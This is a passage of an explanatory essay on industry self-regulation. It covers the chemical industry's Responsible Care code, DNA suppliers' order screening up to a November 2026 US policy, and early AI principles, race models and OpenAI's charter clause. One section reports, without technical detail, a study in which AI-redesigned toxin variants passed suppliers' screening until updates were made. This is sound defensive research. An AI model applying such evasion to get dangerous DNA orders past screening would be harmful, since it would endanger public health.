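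Researchers cannot easily separate these causes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, few outsiders remain to compare with the members.

### A code without inspectors

The chemical industry had also lost the public's trust. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal hurt firms that had nothing to do with it. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

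Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, dates from the mid-1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The American version had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The practices covered emergency planning, pollution, the safety of plants and workers, transport, and what customers did with the products.

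These codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association did not require outside checks, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for doing so.

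A company can free ride by signing a code and ignoring it, whereas the free rider in the earlier example of two developers stayed outside the code. Suppose membership is worth *R* to a chemical company in goodwill, and cutting its pollution would cost *C*. A member gets *R* − *C* if it cuts pollution and *R* if it does nothing. As with the two developers, a penalty changes the choice only if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the gain from doing nothing, here *C*. In the early years of Responsible Care, both the penalty and its probability were close to zero.

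*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the two problems that follow. One is adverse selection, in which the dirtiest companies are especially keen to join because they most need the goodwill. The other is moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects it from criticism. A company can exploit the code this way only while outsiders cannot tell which members are complying. If outsiders discover that members are no cleaner than other companies, *R* falls for every member, including those that complied.

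### Effects on pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested the code by comparing members' and non-members' emissions from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. By this measure, a company improved if its plants became cleaner relative to similar ones.

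The companies that joined the code were larger and better known than those that did not, and their plants were dirtier than others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the code had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

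The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found this comparison difficult because companies decide for themselves whether to join. Those that join may find pollution unusually hard to cut, or may have planned to cut it anyway. To estimate the effect of membership itself, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted membership from influences that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, regulators might put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, leading Dow to join the programme. Its Louisiana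 plant would then become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up in Louisiana. If it did help, the programme would look more effective than it was.

A study published in 2013 found that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel between three and four years of reductions. An earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, produced a main estimate that was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found evidence that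 the programme reduced pollution on average.

The code may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that a company suffers much of the harm from its own accidents, in wrecked equipment, injured staff and lost production, whereas its pollution mostly harms other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A code may therefore help companies do what already serves their interests, even without penalties.

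Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had created the programme. This fits King and Lenox's earlier worry that a polluting industry can improve its public image without polluting less. Pollution hurts the industry mainly through that image, whereas fishermen who overfish run out of fish.

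### The move to outside certification

The industry replied that critics were describing a programme it had already changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council, the renamed trade association, said that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. He also noted that a world summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative of its kind. The new rules and the summit's praise did not refute Lenox's findings about the 1990s. In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's cleaner record mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

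From 2005, the association required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the change in accidents at members' plants after that date with the change at other plants and found no statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports a similar result for emissions.

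| Study | Plants | Years | Effect tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, belonging to about 1,500 companies | 1987–1996 | Membership on emissions | No benefit, and possibly slower improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, published version | 3,278, belonging to 1,759 companies | 1988–2001 | Membership on emissions | 15.9 per cent higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963, belonging to 1,867 companies | 1988–2001 | Membership on accidents | Fewer accidents |
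| Li and colleagues | 1,136, belonging to 566 companies | 1996–2010 | Certification on accidents | No significant effect |
| *Third-Party Certification* | 821 | 1996–2010 | Certification on emissions | No significant effect on average |

Certification may still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. Auditors may also have checked the wrong thing, since a company's management system can pass an audit without the company reducing its emissions.

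In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report saying that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have encouraged the association to bring in auditors, but the studies of certification give little reason to think the auditors changed the results. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, more than 150 companies took part in 2023, with falls in certain emissions and in injury rates. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Responsible Care without figures for companies outside the programme, since non-members also became cleaner in the 1990s.

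### Why the results differed

In both industries, an accident at one company could harm the others. This shared risk probably explains why rivals were willing to organise, but it cannot by itself explain why the results differed. The threat was more serious for nuclear companies because they needed a regulator's permission to keep running, while a chemical company could lose a good deal of public goodwill and still sell its products.

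INPO sent people who understood reactors to watch operators at work, and they recognised a failure of management that the company denied. Responsible Care did not send inspectors at first. King and Lenox suggest that inspectors should be well informed but come from outside the industry, because insiders may go easy on a colleague or use an inspection to hurt a competitor. INPO's teams were not lenient at Peach Bottom, but it is hard to establish whether they were equally tough elsewhere, because INPO kept its reports private.

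Peach Bottom also provides the best evidence that penalties have to reach executives. Poor ratings and a $200,000 fine had little effect on the plant's top executives. They accepted responsibility only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO had taken its complaint to the board, the insurer and the co-owners. Chemical executives signed their companies' self-assessments, but a poor assessment normally led only to an offer of help.

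INPO's membership was complete, but only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. These members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. Low membership limited what the code could achieve across the industry, but it does not explain why members did no better than outsiders. The two cases therefore cannot prove that a code needs nearly everyone to join.

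These cases also cannot show how much INPO could have achieved without a legal backstop, meaning a regulator or law that can act if a voluntary arrangement fails, because the NRC was there throughout. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and think that enforceable sanctions may explain INPO's success. Chemical companies also had to obey environmental laws, but those laws did not require them to meet Responsible Care's own standards. Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, which was badly run, but that does not establish whether better-run plants would have listened to INPO without the NRC behind it.

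Nuclear power companies were also few, and government regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. A power company could usually spend money on safety without losing customers to a less careful one. INPO might have struggled in an industry where companies lost business by being careful, even with the same inspectors and regulator.

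## DNA suppliers that screen their customers, 2009 to 2026

Companies that make DNA to order receive a genetic sequence as a text file and send back the molecule, which customers use in anything from vaccine research to crop breeding. These companies compete on price, so one that checks its orders can lose sales to one that doesn't. Even so, many of the largest suppliers have checked their orders for about twenty years, and for most of that time no law or funding rule required it.

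Suppliers screen customers because a few might use the DNA to make a pathogen. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Published genomes and design software are hard to control because anyone can copy the files. But a sequence can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material, and laboratories have usually paid a supplier to do that. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats this step as the main chokepoint for preventing misuse. It is an incomplete barrier because there are other ways to obtain a pathogen, and benchtop machines now let laboratories make their own DNA.

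### How a supplier checks an order

Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an employee has to decide whether it matters, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. The employee may ask about the customer's institution and the intended use. The supplier then makes the DNA, delays the order or refuses it, and can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

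Human review is the expensive part of screening. Suppose, with invented figures, that software costs $1 per order and flags 2 per cent of orders, each of which costs $100 to review. Screening then adds an average of $3 per order, or 3 per cent of the price of a $100 order. If competition cuts the price to $30 and screening costs stay the same, the share rises to 10 per cent. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how falling DNA prices in the late 2000s left suppliers little margin to pay for expert review. Software that raises fewer false alarms would reduce the cost, but it might also miss more real threats.

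### Rival codes and a single consortium

Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen. Two events then alarmed the wider industry. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking it by accident. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was less than a thousandth of the virus's genome, but the story showed that many suppliers did not check their orders consistently.

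That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for rules they considered sensible. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Another association, founded by five German companies, drafted a code that required human experts to examine the closest match to each order. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed a faster and cheaper method in which software would check orders against a list of worrying sequences and nobody would review the results. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the cheaper method was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months.

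GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) on 19 November 2009. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reproduces their announcement. Members promised to screen customers and to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one international database. A 2017 revision added a commitment not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus.

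### How much of the market screens

The five founders together had 80 per cent of the synthetic DNA market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* gives their share as about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives it as roughly 80 per cent of the industry.

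These are different quantities, and it would be a coincidence if all of them stayed at 80 per cent while the membership grew from 5 companies to 23 by 2022. The original estimate may have been accurate, but repeating it is not evidence of the current share. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members represent the majority of world capacity, which is easier to defend. The 80 per cent claim also concerns gene-length DNA, which made up a small part of the market when the industry began to organise.

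About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), but China has no national policy on screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set a goal that more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers by 2030. The goal implies that the consortium's market share is a poor guide to how many smaller companies screen.

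### Undercutting the members

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a paying customer, while a supplier that skips it may win the sale. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

A supplier can also free ride from inside the consortium, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that applicants had to show they could screen, but did not have to pass another test later. A customer or regulator would therefore struggle to tell a diligent member from one that had become careless.

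Partial coverage helps less here than in the chemical industry. Most pollution disappears if the companies responsible for 80 per cent of it clean up, but if suppliers with 80 per cent of DNA sales screen, a determined customer can look for one of the others. This is harder if the customer does not know which suppliers are lax, so Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave some doubt about which ones are. But secrecy also has a drawback, because honest customers can reward careful suppliers only if they can identify them.

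Members still have selfish reasons to screen. Selling DNA to an attacker could expose a company to liability, and an attack that used purchased DNA would damage the reputation of every supplier. Suppliers therefore have an interest in one another's conduct, as nuclear companies do, but the IGSC has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's visiting inspectors.

Non-profit organizations have made screening easier for companies that cannot build their own systems. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* offers suppliers a list of screening tools, tables of expectations under American policy and a sample form for declaring compliance. EBRC, a non-profit research consortium, worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, on *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis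 Ecosystem* (2025). An international standard for making synthetic DNA gives suppliers a common reference. Shared tools can lower the cost of screening, but suppliers that do not screen will still have lower costs.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Most screening software checks orders for similarity to known threats. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence is less similar to the original, and the new version may still work the same way.

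In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to write altered sequences for a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA suppliers to see whether screening would catch them. Almost all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

A larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Science* in October 2025. It used openly available AI software to generate variants of many hazardous proteins, then tested whether the suppliers' screening programs recognised them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of variants at more than 75,000. The programs did not detect the variants reliably and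 missed thousands of them.

The team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to write and test updates. These greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the natural protein, although a small fraction still passed. Detecting those variants matters most, because many redesigned proteins may not work at all. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep* points out that the tests took place on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

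At a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council read an early version of the researchers' paper and advised them against distributing it. The study appeared nearly two years later, after screening companies had released their updates. Szilard had similarly wanted physicists to delay publication in 1939. The biologists probably had an easier task, because the companies that learned of the weakness wanted to fix it and the researchers could expect to publish once it was fixed.

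The updates do not solve the problem. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be a significant challenge to predict which newly created proteins might be dangerous. Suppliers also have to install each update, and a code that only requires members to screen does not ensure that their software works.

### Screening as a condition of funding

In 2006, an American advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen their customers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to revise and needed no new regulator. The health department published the guidance in 2010.

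The funding condition came in April 2024, as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. The Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that declared they followed its rules. Like the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, it relied on the government's power as a funder, but used that power to influence the researchers' suppliers.

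Federally funded organizations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. If funded customers buy in proportion to their numbers, the condition would apply to 23 to 30 per cent of the world market. It could affect more of the market, because a supplier that sets up screening for these customers may find it simpler to screen everyone.

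The framework's first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one on 13 October 2026. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, and on 5 May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Ossoff (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator to the White House science office, asked in June 2026 whether a new version existed.

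In the meantime, suppliers could not easily tell which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues say Trump's order overrode the funding requirements. But Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the stricter stage was about to begin and that suppliers still lacked the guidance they needed.

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Two staff members of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explain how the replacement differs in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

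| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares that it complies | Uses a screening system that NIST has verified, and obtains certification |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale, with built-in screening to follow | The machine must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
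| Full effect | Planned for October 2026 | Planned for October 2027 |

NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This addresses the weakness in the IGSC's entry test, and the AI study suggests such tests will need repeating as design tools improve. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution, which gives universities a reason to supervise purchases.

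Several biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified support. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work, as quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so many older ones remain in use without the new controls.

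The policy does not bind privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to them can still skip screening and charge less. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will apply the same checks to all customers, but the policy only encourages this.

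Congress could close the gap with a bill introduced in January, which would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). This was easy for them to request because the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. Large suppliers also have a commercial interest in a law, since it would stop rivals from undercutting them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour established companies, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

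## Principles, pledges and models of an AI race, 2013 to 2019

DNA suppliers can screen orders because biologists already know many of the dangerous sequences, but AI researchers in the 2010s had no comparable list of dangers. The systems that worried them most did not exist yet, and some researchers doubted they ever would. Most early agreements on conduct were therefore very general. The main exception was OpenAI's promise to drop out of a race to AGI under certain conditions.

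### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assumed that the winner would gain a very large advantage, so each team had a reason to skimp on safety.

In their model, each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

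A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* represents how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions.

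In the simplest version, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose there are five teams, *e* is 1, *µ* is 2, and every team has chosen a safety level of 0.4. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/2, or 0.005. Beating an equally careful rival is worth 0.4 to the team, so the expected gain is 0.002. But the team also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one-in-five case where it would have won anyway. The expected loss is also 0.002, so no team has a reason to change.

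In general, the teams choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety. In the example, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The chance rises with the number of teams, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by adding risk, and with the enmity between them, because losing is worse for them.

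Teams behave differently once they know their own capability, because a weak team knows it can win only by taking risks and a strong one can be careful. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1.

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the size of the leader's advantage, *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which overtaking is not worthwhile for the second team. This level is *Δ* divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

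The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Information raises the risk because a team can use it to judge when it has to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, but when capabilities are public, even a very capable leader gambles if a rival is close behind.

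There are exceptions in which more information reduces the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability but 42 per cent if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

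Nobody can measure enmity or capability on such a scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case losing one round would matter less.

The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability. The model does not include outsiders who check the teams' precautions, so the finding is not a case against openness in general. A company could keep its progress private while letting inspectors see its safety tests, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims, and encouraging teams to merge.

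### Puerto Rico and the Partnership on AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, tried to get researchers and companies to talk to each other. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting that January between leading AI developers and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers excluded journalists and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. The meeting mainly aimed to find promising research on making AI beneficial, and an open letter and a list of research priorities accompanied it.

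Ten days after the meeting, CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, announced that Elon Musk, who had attended, had given $10 million for such research, most of it technical. In July the institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the awards at about $7 million over three years, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that one of the larger grants, of £1 million, went to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

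The grants helped establish AI safety as a research subject but gave the donors little influence over AI companies. Biologists had depended on NIH's money, but Google and its competitors did not need grants averaging less than $200,000.

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study good practice and discuss it with outsiders. Apple joined in January 2017, and people from outside the companies received half the board seats. Members endorsed broad tenets, such as opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights. The partnership could publish advice but did not inspect or fine its members.

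Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. This is one organization's judgement, and other civil-society members stayed, but Access Now had seen the discussions as a member.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at the centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. They included Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company.

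The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how participants at the Asilomar conference chose their principles. Before the conference, the organisers collected existing views on managing AI, condensed them into a list and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups at the conference then rewrote the principles, added some and, in several cases, wrote competing versions. The organisers asked participants which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent endorsed.

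The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles and has since collected 5,720 signatures. Five principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues such as AI systems that improve themselves. The fifth principle, on avoiding races, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

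Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, justified the principle by the same pressure to finish first that the race model describes. But the principle does not specify any safety standards, or what a team should do if it suspects a rival of ignoring them. A separate principle opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

Requiring 90 per cent support probably favoured wording that people could interpret in different ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But the principle on this bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon, and he was more worried about lost jobs and terrorism. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, objected that the two transparency principles covered only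 AI that had caused harm and AI used in court decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of advanced systems before anything went wrong.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that an invitation-only meeting let technology developers and their allies decide which questions mattered, as scientists had at the earlier Asilomar conference. They also consider many of the principles vague. One, for example, calls for AI to benefit as many people as possible without suggesting how this could happen in an unequal world.

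The complaint about vagueness is well founded. The biologists of 1975 told laboratories which experiments needed an air lock, whereas an AI company could sign all 23 principles without knowing what to change. Blue and Hogan's claim that the process strengthened industry's control over AI governance is harder to establish. The principles did not stop the European Commission from proposing its AI Act just four years later.

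### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more specific commitment in its April 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race that left no time for safety. It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

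In the race model, such a promise would reduce the number of teams, and also the enmity between them if OpenAI meant it. A rival that expected OpenAI to step aside would also have less reason to rush.

But OpenAI did not say who would estimate a rival's chance of success or what would make a project value-aligned, so it could decide, rightly or wrongly, that a competitor was too careless to deserve help. It also did not say whether assistance meant sharing research, lending staff or handing over computers. It planned to settle the specifics in case-by-case agreements, which would require the other project's cooperation. The promise would also take effect just when AGI seemed near, when OpenAI would have the most to lose by giving up.

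Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, but he added no detail about when it would apply.

Three years later, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* without mentioning the clause. He did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could resume competing after this joint delay. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

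That conclusion may be correct, but omitting a promise from a new document does not withdraw it. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact, though in a policy agenda that month OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as its guide. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed. He did not say in his statement of the new principles whether the clause still applied, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

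### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, mention the clause as a possible response to a close race. They also put the two-developer example in a general form. As before, *q* is the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. Letters replace the four payoffs: *a* if both are careful, *b* for being careful alone, *c* for rushing alone and *d* if both rush. A developer does better by being careful if

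*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Each of the five factors changes one of these quantities.

| Factor | Change | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *q* rises | A company explains its release decisions and lets outsiders visit its laboratory |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Companies work together on AI for health or the environment |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Companies share solutions to safety problems, so a careful one falls less far behind |
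| Low advantage | *c* falls | Only companies that follow safety norms get early access to the newest computing power |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Researchers publicise biased AI in criminal justice, so developers see the cost of carelessness |

The values are a developer's own estimates, so better information can sometimes help even if nothing changes in the outside world. For instance, a company that wrongly thinks safety problems are trivial will overestimate what it gains by rushing.

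The factors also affect each other. When two companies are almost level in the race, each has more to gain by cutting corners and therefore less reason to trust the other. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies open up to one another gradually. This leaves neither with much to gain by cheating at any one stage, although trust alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma.

Askell and colleagues derived the factors from game theory and did not test them on AI companies. Some of their examples would also need help from people with conflicting interests, such as a chip supplier who would have to turn away willing customers to reward the careful ones.

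### Whether principles changed behaviour

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents setting out principles for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents' writers disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them. The count shows that endorsing principles had become common, but it does not measure how many organizations acted differently as a result.

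*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) covers 634 programmes published by the end of 2019, including principles, standards and codes. Only about 30 per cent publicly described any means of enforcement. Some of the others may have had private arrangements, but a customer or journalist could not have used those to make a company keep its promises.

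A code could still work without penalties if reading it led people to make better decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that posed ethical problems at work. Some participants also received the code of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and an instruction to consider it, while a control group did not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' decisions.

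This is the most direct of the three studies because it compares people who saw a code with people who did not. But its scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants had no colleagues to disapprove of them and no jobs at stake. The result suggests that handing developers a code is not enough, but it does not rule out an effect from a code that managers enforce or that a profession teaches over many years.

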